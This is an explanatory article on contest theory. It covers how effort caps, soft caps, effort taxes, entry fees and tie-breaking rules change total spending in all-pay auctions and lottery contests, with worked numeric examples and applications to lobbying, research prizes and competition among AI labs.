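# Effort caps, taxes and entry fees as tools for limiting contest spending

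## Contests, wasted spending and the tools for limiting it

In economics, a contest is a competition in which every participant pays for its effort, win or lose. Examples include firms lobbying for the same government contract and engineering teams competing for a research prize. Several recent papers also treat the race to build more capable AI as a contest. Unlike a losing bidder in an ordinary auction, who keeps the money, a losing contestant has already spent it. Rivals can therefore all end up worse off than if they had all spent less.

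Effort caps, effort taxes and entry fees are common tools for limiting such spending in politics, sport and industrial policy. However, Che and Gale showed in *Caps on Political Lobbying* that a cap on each lobbyist's spending can increase total lobbying spending.

Effort, or a bid, is what a contestant puts in that counts toward winning, such as campaign money, engineering hours or computer chips. A contestant's valuation is what winning the prize is worth to it. Its outlay is the cost of its effort plus any tax, fine or fee.

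### Lobbies, prize hunters and AI labs

Much of the theory began with lobbying. Bloomberg Government put US lobbying spending in 2025 at about $5.3 billion, based on federal disclosure filings. Election spending has the same structure. In the 2026 primaries, two rival networks of super PACs (American political committees that may spend without limit if they stay independent of the candidates) fought over AI policy. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, counted $50.7 million in spending by the two networks, including $21.3 million to support or oppose a single congressional candidate, Alex Bores, who had written an AI regulation bill in the New York legislature. Bores lost, and neither side got its money back. To the extent that the two sides' advertisements offset each other, both could have spent less and got the same result.

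Research prizes can attract far more spending than they pay out. The Ansari X Prize offered $10 million to the first non-governmental team to fly to space twice within two weeks. According to XPRIZE's *Mojave Aerospace Ventures Wins The Competition That Started It All*, 26 teams invested over $100 million in total. IEEE Spectrum's *X Prize Update* reported that even the winner spent more than twice the prize. But the teams also wanted prestige and a head start in commercial spaceflight, so winning may have been worth well over $10 million to them. The tenfold ratio of spending to purse is therefore weak evidence that they miscalculated.

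AI companies, too, spend money before anyone knows who will win. "By the time you need it, it's too late," Alphabet's president, Ruth Porat, said of investment in October 2026 (quoted in Lake, 2026, *Alphabet President Ruth Porat on how Google is funding AI to win*). In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models three labs that each choose what share of their computing power to put into making models more capable. A lab gains commercially from arriving ahead of its rivals, but a catastrophe caused by any lab would destroy the stakes of all three. In the model, racing labs take 18 months to go from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. They would take 69 months under a limit that binds every lab equally and is chosen to maximize the labs' own joint payoff. Gan took the 18 months from a published scenario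 and fitted the strength of the contest to match it, so the gap illustrates how rivalry could affect the pace of development but does not estimate its actual effect.

### Two ways of picking the winner

How much contestants spend depends on how effort affects their chances of winning. Most of the literature uses one of two rules for this. Both are illustrated here with a contest in which the stronger contestant values the prize at 180 and the weaker one values it at 60.

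In an all-pay auction, the contestant who exerts the most effort is certain to win. *The all-pay auction with complete information* (Baye, Kovenock and de Vries, 1996) lists lobbying, research races, political campaigns and job promotions among its applications. Che and Gale apply the model to a politician who cannot openly sell a contract and gives it to whichever lobbyist spends more. She may want the contributions, or she may be public-spirited but unable to see who values the contract more, so she uses spending as the best available evidence.

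The higher valuation is v₁ and the lower is v₂. With no limit on bids, the stronger contestant's expected effort is v₂/2, which is 30 here, and the weaker's is v₂²/(2v₁), which is 10. The stronger contestant wins with probability 1 − v₂/(2v₁), or 5/6.

These are averages, because both contestants randomize their bids. If either always made the same bid, its rival would bid slightly more or, if that were unprofitable, nothing, in which case a lower bid would have won. The stronger contestant can also secure the prize by bidding just over 60, more than the weaker could ever profitably bid, so the weaker expects no profit from competing and stays out two times in three. At that frequency, the stronger expects the same profit from a tiny bid, which wins the 180 two times in three, as from a bid of 60, which always wins and leaves 120 after subtracting the bid.

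In a lottery contest, the chance of winning equals one's share of total effort, as if each unit of effort were a ticket in a draw. Contestants don't need to randomize their effort, because slightly more effort raises the chance of winning only slightly. *Hunting for the discouragement effect in contests* (Drugov and Ryvkin, 2020) gives the stronger contestant's effort as v₁²v₂/(v₁+v₂)² and the weaker contestant's as v₁v₂²/(v₁+v₂)², which in this example are 33.75 and 11.25.

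| With no limit, valuations 180 and 60 | All-pay auction | Lottery contest |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger's expected effort | 30 | 33.75 |
| Weaker's expected effort | 10 | 11.25 |
| Total expected effort | 40 | 45 |
| Chance that the stronger wins | 5/6 | 3/4 |
| Stronger's expected profit | 120 | 101.25 |
| Weaker's expected profit | 0 | 3.75 |

The lottery contest and the all-pay auction both belong to a family of rules that raise each contestant's effort to a power r before working out the shares. Setting r = 1 gives the lottery, and as r grows without limit the contest turns into the all-pay auction. Most real contests presumably lie between the two, with effort mattering a lot but luck still playing a part. *Heterogeneity, leveling the playing field, and affirmative action in contests* (Chowdhury, Esteve-González and Mukherjee, 2023) points out that the lottery's shares can also be read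 literally, as slices of a divisible prize. That reading may suit AI companies better than winner-takes-all, since a lab that comes second still has customers. The choice of rule matters for policy. *Lottery versus All-Pay Auction Models of Lobbying* (Fang, 2002) showed that Che and Gale's perverse effect of caps does not carry over to the lottery.

### Why holding back is hard

The lottery contest illustrates the overspending. If both contestants halved their efforts, to 16.875 and 5.625, their shares of the total would stay at three quarters and one quarter, so their chances of winning would not change. Together they would save 22.5.

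The bargain would not last if each contestant were free to break it. If the weaker contestant spends 5.625, the stronger does best by going back up to about 26.2. If the stronger spends 16.875, the weaker does best by spending about 14.9, which is more than it spent before the bargain. A contestant who adds effort raises its own chance of winning by lowering the other's, but counts only its own gain.

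AI executives describe their position in similar terms. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) opens with a January 2026 exchange in which Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, was willing to advocate a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but said "it's very hard to have an enforceable agreement". The analogy only partly fits Fudenberg and Koh's model. When the risk of disaster is low compared with the profit from going further, each of the two firms keeps developing regardless of what its rival does, much as in the lottery contest. When the risk is high, each prefers to stop if the other stops, and neither has a reason to cheat if both can immediately see whether the other has stopped.

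### Facing a stronger rival

In the all-pay auction, two contestants who both valued the prize at 60 would each put in 30 on average. If one valuation rises to 180, the weaker contestant's expected effort falls from 30 to 10, while the stronger's stays at 30. Economists call a weaker contestant's tendency to cut effort or drop out against a stronger one the discouragement effect. It partly explains why lobbying outlays are often small compared with the favours at stake. Hillman and Riley (1989) argued in *Politically Contestable Rents and Transfers* that unequal valuations deter low-valuation contenders, which leaves few active lobbyists and modest spending.

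Whether inequality also lowers *total* effort is less settled. In the all-pay auction above, the total drops from 60 to 40. In the lottery contest, the same change lowers the weaker contestant's effort from 15 to 11.25 but raises the total from 30 to 45, because the stronger contestant now has more to gain. The effect also depends on the baseline. Inequality seems to cut the lottery total from 60 to 45 if the 180-and-60 pair is compared with two contestants at 120 each, which keeps the average valuation fixed, but the total does not change if the sole comparison is with two contestants at 90 each. Drugov and Ryvkin conclude from such examples that, at least in one-shot contests, the general claim that inequality depresses total effort has no robust theoretical foundation. The sports studies they collect also have mixed findings. A superstar in the field seems to worsen rivals' results in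 golf and chess and to improve them in sprinting and swimming. Under both rules used here, though, a weaker contestant does reduce its effort when its rival's valuation rises.

### What a cap, a tax and a fee each change

A cap changes which efforts are feasible. Under a rigid cap of 25, neither contestant may put in more than 25, even if it is willing to. A soft cap lets contestants exceed the limit at extra cost, such as a fine.

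An effort tax raises the cost of effort but lets contestants choose any level of it. A tax of 20 percent raises the cost of each unit from 1 to 1.2. A subsidy is a negative tax.

An entry fee affects who takes part in a contest. Contestants pay it once, before competing, so it doesn't change the cost of each additional unit of effort. In the lottery contest, the weaker contestant expects a profit of only 3.75, so a fee of 5 would keep it out. The stronger contestant could then take the prize with a token effort. An organizer can also hold an entry auction, selling a limited number of places to the highest bidders.

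### Effort, outlay, waste and the right winner

"Reducing spending" in a contest can mean reducing any of four quantities, and a policy can lower one while raising another.

Effort and outlay differ when contestants face different costs. Baye and colleagues note that a difference in ability is equivalent to a difference in valuation. Suppose winning is worth 180 to both contestants, but the weaker pays 3 for each unit of effort. Dividing its payoffs by 3 gives those of a contestant who values the prize at 60 and pays 1 per unit, so it behaves the same way. Its expected effort in the all-pay auction is still 10, but its expected outlay is 30, as large as the stronger's. Taxes and fees also make effort and outlay differ. For example, a tax that halved effort while doubling its price would leave outlay unchanged.

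Waste is the part of contest spending that benefits nobody. A campaign contribution may be objectionable on other grounds, but it wastes nothing because it transfers money from the lobbyist to the politician. Che and Gale contrast such contributions with spending on opinion surveys and advertising, and with in-kind gifts that the politician values at less than they cost. Revenue from taxes and entry fees is also a transfer, to whoever collects it.

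The type of contest also affects how often the stronger contestant wins. If the stronger always won, the prize would be worth 180 to its holder. In the all-pay auction, the weaker wins one time in six, which reduces the prize's average value by 20. In the lottery contest, the weaker wins one time in four, which reduces it by 30. If a government replaced the all-pay auction with a coin toss, effort would fall from 40 to zero, but the weaker contestant would win half the time and the average loss in the prize's value would rise from 20 to 60. Society would be as well off as before if all 40 units of effort had been wasted, and worse off if any of that effort had benefited someone.

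All of this assumes that the contestants' valuations are a good guide to what society should want, but they can be a poor one. In an example from Baye and colleagues, would-be monopolists lobby against a consumer group over a public utility. The consumers have more at stake than any producer, because under a monopoly they would lose both the amount the monopolist gains in profit and the value of the trade that no longer takes place. They should therefore be the stronger contestant. But Che and Gale point out that members of a diffuse group such as consumers tend to free-ride on one another's spending, so the group bids as if it valued winning less than it does. Where that happens, a policy that helps the apparently weaker side to win can be an improvement.

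Contest designers also differ on whether they want more effort or less. According to Scientific American, the X Prize's sponsor counted on competitors to invest much more than the purse, and so would have had no use for a tool that reduced their spending. *Tie-breaks and bid-caps in all-pay auctions* (Szech 2015) opens with Olympic weightlifting, where organizers want athletes to exert themselves, and draws on Che and Gale's theorem that a cap can increase effort. Che and Gale had offered the theorem as a warning to legislators who hoped a cap would reduce lobbying. Other designers are not concerned with total effort. Chowdhury and colleagues mention research contests, where the sponsor may care only about the winner's effort, and recruitment, where the aim is to pick the best candidate.

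## Rigid caps between unequal contestants

Che and Gale found in 1998 that a cap can raise total spending in all-pay auctions between unequal contestants. The increase can be as much as 50% in the running example and almost 100% in extreme cases.

In their model, a single rigid cap, m, applies to both contestants, and a fair coin decides the winner if the two bids are equal. Each unit of effort costs 1 and there are no taxes or fees, so effort, outlay and spending are equal. A cap of v₂ or more has no effect, because neither contestant would bid more than v₂ without a cap. The effect of a lower cap depends on whether it is above or below v₂/2, which is 30 in the example.

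### Caps above half the weaker's valuation

Without a cap, the stronger contestant's bid is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 60, and so is the weaker's when it competes at all. With a cap of 45, a contestant who would have bid more has to come down to 45. Contestants then move bids slightly below the cap up to it, because a bid of 44 costs almost as much as a bid of 45 but loses to a rival at the cap, whereas a bid of 45 ties and wins half the time. Once neither contestant can gain by changing its bids, nobody bids between 30 and 45.

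This gap begins at the bid b′ that leaves the weaker contestant indifferent between bidding b′ and bidding m. The stronger contestant bids b or less with probability b/v₂, for any b up to b′, and otherwise bids m. If the weaker contestant bids b′, it wins with probability b′/v₂, so its expected winnings are b′ and its expected profit is zero. If it bids m, it beats every bid up to b′ and wins half of the ties, so its expected winnings are (v₂ + b′)/2. Its expected profit must again be zero, so m = (v₂ + b′)/2, or b′ = 2m − v₂.

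The cap is thus halfway between b′ and v₂, which explains why total spending does not change. It replaces bids spread evenly between b′ and v₂, which averaged m, with bids of exactly m. The odds also stay the same, because when both contestants bid in that range, each was equally likely to be higher, and now a coin toss decides between them. For every cap between v₂/2 and v₂, expected spending remains v₂(v₁+v₂)/2v₁, or 40, and the stronger contestant still wins five times in six.

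Under a cap of 45, the stronger contestant's average bid is still 30. The cap could easily look effective, though, because that contestant bids exactly the limit half the time.

### Caps below half the weaker's valuation

Under a cap of 25, a weaker contestant who values the prize at 60 can bid 25 and at worst tie. A tie gives it an even chance of winning, worth 30 on average, so the bid is profitable whatever the stronger contestant does. The stronger contestant has even more reason to bid 25. Any lower bid would certainly lose to a bid of 25, so both contestants always bid the cap and together spend 50.

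For any cap m below v₂/2, both contestants bid m, so they spend 2m in total. If m is above v₂(v₁+v₂)/(4v₁), which is 20 here, that is more than they would spend without a cap. Caps between 20 and 30 therefore increase spending, and caps below 20 reduce it.

| Cap (valuations 180 and 60) | Total spending | Chance that the stronger wins | Average value of the prize to its winner | Stronger's expected profit | Weaker's expected profit |
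|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 5/6 | 160 | 120 | 0 |
| 45 | 40 | 5/6 | 160 | 120 | 0 |
| 29 | 58 | 1/2 | 120 | 61 | 1 |
| 25 | 50 | 1/2 | 120 | 65 | 5 |
| 20 | 40 | 1/2 | 120 | 70 | 10 |
| 10 | 20 | 1/2 | 120 | 80 | 20 |

The increase comes entirely from the weaker contestant. A cap of 25 lowers the stronger contestant's expected effort from 30 to 25 but raises the weaker's from 10 to 25. A cap between 30 and 60 prevents the stronger from securing the prize with a bid just above 60, but matching the stronger every time is still not worthwhile for the weaker, which stays out as often as it would without a cap. With a cap below 30, matching becomes worthwhile, and the stronger cannot bid higher to deter the weaker.

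Olszewski and Siegel (2016) explain in *Bid Caps in Contests* that as soon as the cap falls below the critical level, the weaker contestant moves all of its zero bids up to the cap. In the example, total spending jumps from 40 to almost 60. At a cap of exactly 30, the theory allows any total from 40 to 60, because the stronger contestant bids 30 and the weaker may do so with any probability from one third to one.

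Che and Gale compare the cap to a handicap. A common limit can make a contest closer, much as restraining only the favorite could, while appearing to treat both sides alike. They suggest that, by the same logic, limiting each firm's spending on research and development could increase total spending and shorten the expected time to an innovation.

The size of the effect depends on how unequal the contestants are. Total spending approaches v₂ as the cap approaches v₂/2 from below, so the ratio of spending with a cap to spending without one can approach 2v₁/(v₁+v₂), which is 1.5 in the example. If the valuations were 66 and 60, this limit would be only about 1.05, and only caps between 28.6 and 30 would raise spending. Between equals the limit is 1, so a cap can't increase spending. The limit approaches 2 as the stronger contestant's valuation grows. Since the lower end of the harmful range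 is always above v₂/4, a regulator facing two contestants could be sure of reducing their spending by setting the cap below a quarter of the weaker's valuation, but would need at least a rough idea of that valuation.

### What the cap costs

Under any cap below 30, both contestants spend up to the limit and have equal chances of winning. The average value of the prize to its winner falls from 160 to 120. In general, this value falls by (v₁−v₂)²/2v₁, however tight the cap is. A cap of 25 therefore does harm in two ways, by increasing spending and by giving the prize more often to the contestant who values it less. A cap of 10 reduces spending by 20 but still lowers the average value of the prize to its winner by 40.

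Whether the saving justifies the loss depends partly on how much of the effort was waste. Che and Gale assume that a fraction τ of each unit of effort is wasted and the rest goes to the politician. Under a tight cap, total surplus (the value of the prize minus the waste) is then (v₁+v₂)/2 − 2τm. In the example, this is 120 − 2τm, compared with 160 − 40τ without a cap. Even if all effort is waste, the uncapped contest yields 120 and any tight cap above zero yields less.

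That result depends on the threefold gap between the valuations. If they were instead 90 and 60, and all effort were waste, a cap of 10 would cut spending from 50 to 20 but lower the prize's average value to the winner only from 80 to 75. Surplus would therefore rise from 30 to 55. Caps help most when the contestants are close to equal, because it then matters little who wins.

Inequality also affects who would agree to a cap. In the contest with valuations of 180 and 60, any cap below 30 benefits the weaker contestant but reduces the stronger's expected profit from 120 to less than 90. With valuations of 90 and 60, any cap below 15 benefits both. Under these rules, a cap can benefit both contestants only if the stronger's valuation is less than twice the weaker's.

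### Who wins a tie

Under a tight cap, every all-pay auction can end in a tie, and the tie-breaking rule then decides the winner. Without a cap, exact ties almost never happen, so the rule is irrelevant. Szech (2015) gives an example of such rules from weightlifting. At the 1896 Olympics, two weightlifters tied for the highest lift, and the jury gave the title to the one with the better style. By 2015, the sport was awarding ties to the lighter athlete.

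Let α be the stronger contestant's chance of winning a tie. Both contestants are willing to bid the cap m if it exceeds neither αv₁, the stronger's expected winnings, nor (1−α)v₂, the weaker's. Improving the weaker contestant's odds lets the organizer raise the cap without driving that contestant out, up to the point where the stronger would rather drop out. Szech showed that total spending is highest when the two limits are equal, at α = v₂/(v₁+v₂) and m = v₁v₂/(v₁+v₂). In the example, the stronger wins a quarter of ties, the cap is 45 and the total is 90. The contestants' combined expected winnings are also 90, so they spend everything they expect to win.

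A simpler rule gives every tie to the weaker contestant. Combined with a cap just below 60, it raises spending to 80. Nobody would bid above 60 even without the cap, but the cap lets the weaker contestant secure the prize by bidding the maximum allowed. It does so two times in three, as often as it would have stayed out of the uncapped contest. The stronger contestant's chance of winning falls from five in six to one in six.

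Giving every tie to the stronger contestant has the opposite effect. The weaker gains nothing by matching a rival at the cap, so the stronger can still shut it out, and with a lower bid than before. Spending then falls under any cap below 60, as one would expect. Szech's formulas give a total of 25 for a cap of 30. The stronger wins 23 times in 24, which raises the average value of the prize from 160 to 175. A regulator who wants less spending and trusts the valuations would do better on both counts with this rule than with the same cap and a fair coin, though the rule is not neutral between the contestants.

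Che and Gale's result also holds under some uneven tie-breaking rules. In the example, some caps increase spending as long as the stronger contestant wins fewer than two thirds of ties. For very unequal contestants, the highest total spending under a cap approaches twice the uncapped amount if a fair coin breaks ties, three times if the weaker contestant wins all ties, and four times under Szech's best rule. These predictions assume that contestants calculate their best strategies. Llorente-Saguer, Sheremeta and Szech later tested them on paid participants.

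### Different limits for different contestants

Contestants may also face different limits, because a regulator handicaps one of them, because one has less money, or because one chooses to hold back. Hart (2016), in *Allocation Games with Caps*, solved the two-contestant case by splitting it into two problems. The first, which Hart calls a Captain Lotto game, takes each contestant's average effort as fixed and finds how each should vary effort around that average, within its own limit, to beat the rival as often as possible. The second finds which average each contestant should choose. Hart found that unequal caps can increase effort significantly.

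Cohen, Levi and Sela (2017), in *All-Pay Auctions with Asymmetric Effort Constraints*, give total effort as 3v₂/2 − v₂²/2v₁ when a limit just below v₂ applies only to the stronger contestant. This comes to 80, the same as when the weaker contestant wins all ties. The two arrangements are nearly equivalent because a contestant who can bid slightly more than its rival's limit does not need to win ties at that limit.

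The same equivalence applies to tighter limits on only one contestant. A limit of 30 on the stronger contestant alone would reduce total spending from 40 to 35, while a limit above about 34 would increase it. A limit of 30 on the weaker contestant alone would reduce the total to 25.

Profits respond even more sharply. In the model of Cohen and colleagues, the contestant with the lower limit expects to earn nothing, while the other expects to earn its own valuation minus its rival's limit. If a stronger contestant promised never to bid 60 or more, and its rival believed the promise, its expected profit would fall from 120 to zero. Under a common cap of 45 it would keep the full 120, even though that cap could be stricter than the limit it set for itself.

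With three contestants, a higher limit can outweigh a low valuation. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, the contestants value the prize at 10, 8 and 7 and have limits of 3, 4 and 5. Only the third expects a profit, although it values the prize least, because it can bid 5, which neither rival can match, and make a profit of 2.

### A judge with a preference

So far, the politician who awards the prize has cared only about who spends more. Most politicians also have views on the policies that lobbyists want. Pastine and Pastine (2009), in *Politician preferences, law-abiding lobbyists and caps on political contributions*, express such a preference as a sum of money. If the preference is worth 10, the lobbyist on the other side must outspend the favored one by more than 10 to win. They assume the politician follows this rule, rather than taking the money and doing as she likes, so that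 lobbyists will keep contributing in future.

Under a common cap, the lobbyist the politician favors never has to spend up to the limit. If the cap is 25 and the preference is worth 10, the favored lobbyist can secure the prize by spending slightly more than 15, because its rival can't spend more than 25. The cap therefore constrains only the disfavored lobbyist, and tightening it makes that lobbyist less willing to compete. Pastine and Pastine proved that once a cap binds, lowering it always reduces expected contributions, however slight the preference. A cap no larger than the preference ends contributions, because the disfavored lobbyist can no longer win.

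Introducing a cap can still have the perverse effect of raising total spending if the politician favors the weaker lobbyist by less than the gap between the valuations, which is 120 in the example. Suppose the preference is worth 10. Without a cap, the stronger lobbyist spends 10 more than it would without the preference, which raises the total from 40 to 50, and it still wins five times in six. It can secure the prize by spending just over 70. A cap just below 70 removes that option and gives the weaker lobbyist the advantage, and the total jumps to about 87. The total then falls as the cap tightens, dropping below 50 once the cap is below about 48.

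The table compares the effects of different judges on the example, using the formulas of Szech and of Pastine and Pastine.

| How the judge decides | Total with no cap | Highest total with a cap | Total with a cap of 25 | Stronger's chance of winning with a cap of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference, fair coin for ties | 40 | almost 60 | 50 | 50% |
| All ties to the weaker | 40 | almost 80 | 28 | 3% |
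| All ties to the stronger | 40 | below 40 | 22 | 97% |
| Preference for the weaker worth 10 | 50 | almost 87 | 18 | 2% |
| Preference for the stronger worth 10 | 31 | below 31 | 12 | 98% |

A cap of 25 increases spending only in the top row. In every other row, it cuts total spending by more than a quarter but also makes the winner almost certain. A regulator who knew the two valuations but was wrong about the judge could therefore be wrong about whether the cap raises or lowers spending.

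Pastine and Pastine also question whether total contributions are the right thing to measure. They would rather measure how likely money is to make the politician act against her own preference. If her preference for the weaker lobbyist is worth 10 to her, that probability is five in six without a cap and two in nine under a cap just below 70, even though contributions are much higher under the cap. By this measure, a tighter cap always reduces the influence of money.

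*Politician preferences and caps on political lobbying* (Pastine and Pastine, 2006) finds that a tighter cap on lobbying always increases welfare if the politician's preference perfectly reflects the public's. If the lobbyists' valuations instead capture all social costs and benefits, a cap increases welfare only if the politician favors the side that values the prize more.

Their model also makes it harder to tell from data whether a limit binds. In Che and Gale's model, contributions cluster at the cap. When the judge favors one lobbyist, that lobbyist's contributions cluster below the cap, at a distance that depends on how strong the preference is on each issue, and its rival almost never gives exactly the maximum. Only 4 percent of contributions from political action committees to US congressional candidates were at or near the limit, and researchers had argued from this that the limits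 did not bind. If politicians have preferences, that figure would also be consistent with a binding limit.

Unequal skill at turning money into influence can overturn Che and Gale's result in the same way. Pastine and Pastine (2022), in *Equilibrium existence and expected payoffs in all-pay auctions with constraints*, point out that Che and Gale's model requires both donors to be equally effective. If they differ at all, the same limit on money puts different limits on their influence. Pastine and Pastine apply this to elections and find that a moderate limit can help a charismatic outsider, while a very tight one helps the incumbent. Suppose an incumbent starts with an advantage worth 10 units of spending, but each unit the outsider spends counts for 1.5. Under a limit of 30, the outsider can reach a score of 45 and the incumbent 40. Under a limit of 15, the outsider can reach only 22.5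 and the incumbent 25. If both value winning enough to spend up to the limit, whoever can reach the higher score has the advantage.

### More than two contestants

A cap can also draw in contestants who would otherwise stay out. Suppose that a third contestant values the prize at 45. Without a cap, this contestant does not compete, and the other two still spend 40. Che and Gale describe an equilibrium in which k contestants bid the cap if it lies between v_{k+1}/(k+1) and v_k/k, where v_k is the k-th highest valuation. Under a cap of 16, two contestants bid and the total is 32. Under a cap of 14, a one-in-three chance of winning 45 is worth 15, so the third contestant also bids and the total rises to 42. Tightening a cap that had reduced spending can thus raise spending above its uncapped level. In this example, the tighter cap also lowers the average value of the prize to its winner from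 120 to 95.

Olszewski and Siegel show that a rigid cap always reduces total effort in contests with very many contestants and prizes, such as competition for university places, if each unit of effort costs the same. A cap can raise total effort between two unequal contestants because they face very different rivals, so a slight change in the cap can bring the weaker one in all at once. In a large contest, everyone faces nearly the same competition, so a small change in the cap has only a small effect.

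In one of their examples, rescaled here, contestants' valuations are spread evenly from 0 to 180, and there are enough prizes for half the contestants. Without a cap, those with valuations above 90 bid 90 and win, and average effort across all contestants is 45. Under a cap of 45, everyone with a valuation above 60 bids the cap and has a three-in-four chance of a prize. More contestants take part, but average effort falls to 30.

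This rule can fail for effort when the cost of each extra unit rises, but it still holds for contestants' costs. Suppose each unit above 45 cost 4 instead of 1. Without a cap, the winners would bid only 56.25, still at a cost of 90, and average effort would be about 28. A cap of 45 would raise average effort to 30 and reduce the average cost from 45 to 30. The published version of the work, *Bid caps in large contests* (2019), states that a rigid cap always reduces total costs in such contests but can increase total effort if costs rise steeply enough.

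### The assumptions behind the result

Che and Gale's result holds only if the contestants are few and clearly unequal, the judge treats them almost exactly alike at the cap, and the highest effort is certain to win. *Bid Caps in Noisy Contests* (Fu, Wu and Zhu, 2023) finds that when luck also affects who wins, an organizer who wants to maximize total effort should impose no cap.

The cap must also be rigid. In a later exchange, Che and Gale discussed a finding that a cap has no such effect in their basic model if contestants can exceed it at a gradually rising cost.

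*Caps in asymmetric all-pay auctions with incomplete information* reports that a cap can increase total bids even when each of two contestants knows only its own valuation, provided that they are unequal from the start.

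## Soft caps, effort taxes and rebates

Many real limits are soft. After Israel's 1999 election, the authorities fined winner Ehud Barak's party $3.2 million for campaign finance violations, including raising $1.2 million illegally, but the election result stood. Kaplan and Wettstein (2006) begin *Caps on Political Lobbying: Comment* with this case and prove that when a cap raises the cost of effort without a sudden jump, contestants put in less effort, but their expected outlays and chances of winning stay the same. A uniform effort tax has the same effects.

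### Why outlay stays the same

Let c(x) be the amount a contestant must spend to exert effort x, including any fine or tax. Kaplan and Wettstein assume that c(x) is the same for both contestants, starts at zero and rises continuously. The stronger contestant can then guarantee itself a profit of v₁ − v₂, because the weaker will never spend more than v₂.

The contestants can't both choose the same effort with positive probability, since either could then win every tie by adding a tiny amount of effort. At the lowest effort that anyone makes, at least one contestant is therefore certain to lose and so earns no profit. This must be the weaker contestant, because the stronger has a guaranteed profit. The stronger can't earn more than v₁ − v₂, because its highest outlay would then be below v₂ and the weaker could profitably outbid it.

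Contestants randomize only among efforts that earn them the same expected profit. If F₁(x) and F₂(x) are the probabilities that the stronger's and the weaker's efforts are no more than x, then v₁F₂(x) − c(x) = v₁ − v₂ and v₂F₁(x) − c(x) = 0. Rearranging gives

F₁(x) = c(x)/v₂ and F₂(x) = (v₁ − v₂ + c(x))/v₁.

Effort enters these formulas only through its cost. In the running example, the stronger contestant's outlay is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 60, whatever the shape of c(x). In their published reply, Che and Gale suggest thinking of contestants as choosing an outlay rather than an effort. A soft cap changes how much effort each outlay buys, but a larger outlay still buys more effort, so the contestant who spends more still wins.

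Suppose contestants whose effort exceeds 25 pay a fine equal to the excess. A contestant who spends 60 in total then puts only 42.5 into effort and pays 17.5 in fines. Total expected effort falls from 40 to about 33, and fines make up the other 7. A rigid cap of 25 would instead raise total effort to 50.

A heavier fine does not make the two results converge. With a fine of 100 for each unit of excess, total effort falls further, to about 26.5. No bid exceeds 25.35, but the stronger contestant can still outbid the weaker one in the narrow range above the cap.

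A fixed penalty for any breach works differently because the cost of bidding jumps at the cap. If any bid above 25 incurred a penalty of 100, the stronger contestant would not break a tie at 25, since winning for certain would add only 90 to its expected winnings. Both would bid 25, as under a rigid cap. Whether a cap raises or lowers effort can therefore depend more on the form of the penalty than on its size.

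### A uniform tax compared with a cap

A tax at rate t makes the cost of effort, c(x), equal to (1+t)x. In the example, total effort falls to 40/(1+t), while total outlay, including the tax, stays at 40. The difference is tax revenue. At a rate of 25 percent, effort is 32 and revenue is 8.

The same holds in a lottery contest, where equal tax rates leave each contestant's share of total effort equal to its share of total outlay. *Optimal reimbursement schemes in contests* (Chowdhury, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) gives formulas for a uniform subsidy that also cover a tax. A 25 percent tax lowers total effort from 45 to 36 and raises 9 in revenue. The contestants' expected profits remain 101.25 and 3.75.

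Glazer and Konrad (1999), in *Taxation of rent-seeking activities*, considered taxes on lobbying expenditure and on profits under both kinds of contest. They identified conditions under which a tax raises revenue without reducing firms' profits. A profit tax can also leave effort unchanged if losing contestants receive a refund on their losses at the tax rate. A 25 percent tax then shrinks every possible gain and loss by a quarter, so nobody has a reason to change their effort, although after-tax profits fall.

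The table compares a tax and a rigid cap that each halve total effort in the all-pay auction.

| Valuations 180 and 60 | No limit | Tax of 100 percent | Rigid cap of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total effort | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| Tax revenue | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Average value of the prize to its winner | 160 | 160 | 120 |
| Stronger's expected profit | 120 | 120 | 80 |
| Weaker's expected profit | 0 | 0 | 20 |

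If all effort is waste, society gains the value of the prize minus effort, which is 140 under the tax, 120 with no limit and 100 under the cap. But the weaker contestant would prefer the cap.

These gains depend on what happens to the money. Kaplan and Wettstein point out that fines may finance something more useful than the contest. But a penalty such as a ban from future competition destroys value instead of transferring it. Whoever receives the effort also loses. For example, a politician who collects contributions would receive 20 instead of 40, unless the tax revenue went to her.

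Neutrality can also hold when each contestant knows only its own valuation. Minchuk and Sela (2024), in *Carrots and sticks*, found that in all-pay auctions of this kind, an effort tax leaves the sum of effort and tax revenue unchanged if each unit of effort costs the same. A tax on the winner's profit raises that sum. It discourages most contestants, but not those with the highest valuations, because they almost always win and can deduct the cost of their effort from the taxed profit.

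### Contestants with different costs

Kaplan and Wettstein assumed that both contestants face the same costs. Che and Gale's reply shows that a soft cap can raise total outlay when their costs differ. The effect depends on whether the cap narrows the gap between the contestants, a change Che and Gale call an equalizing shift.

In the earlier case, both contestants value winning at 180, but effort costs the weaker one 3 per unit instead of 1, and total outlay is 60. If they are lobbyists and the weaker one's effort costs more because it is a poor fundraiser, a fine is also three times as hard for it to pay. The fine then raises both lobbyists' costs in the same proportion, so total outlay stays at 60.

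Prison is different because fundraising skill doesn't make a prison sentence easier to bear. Suppose the limit is zero and each unit of effort carries an expected punishment that either lobbyist would pay 1 to avoid. The stronger lobbyist's cost per unit rises from 1 to 2 and the weaker's from 3 to 4, so the weaker's cost is twice the stronger's instead of three times. By Che and Gale's formulas, total effort falls from 40 to 33.75, but the lobbyists' total cost rises from 60 to 90. The stronger lobbyist's chance of winning falls from 5/6 to 3/4.

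A money tax has the same effect if it charges both contestants 1 per unit of effort, regardless of what each unit cost them to produce. A levy per computer chip could therefore intensify competition between AI firms with different costs, while a levy at a fixed percentage of their spending would not. In the example, however, 33.75 of the 90 would be tax revenue.

A soft cap on money can also raise total cost by constraining only the better fundraiser, who relies more on money than on other forms of effort.

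### Taxing only one contestant

Taxing only the stronger contestant's effort also narrows the gap. At tax rate t, that contestant behaves as if it valued the prize at 180/(1+t) and effort were untaxed. A 200 percent tax lowers that valuation to 60, the same as the weaker contestant's, and raises total effort from 40 to 60.

The increase comes entirely from the weaker contestant, which is no longer discouraged. The stronger contestant's effort stays at 30, but its outlay rises to 90 and its expected profit falls from 120 to zero. The tax reduces total effort below its original level only if it exceeds about 296 percent.

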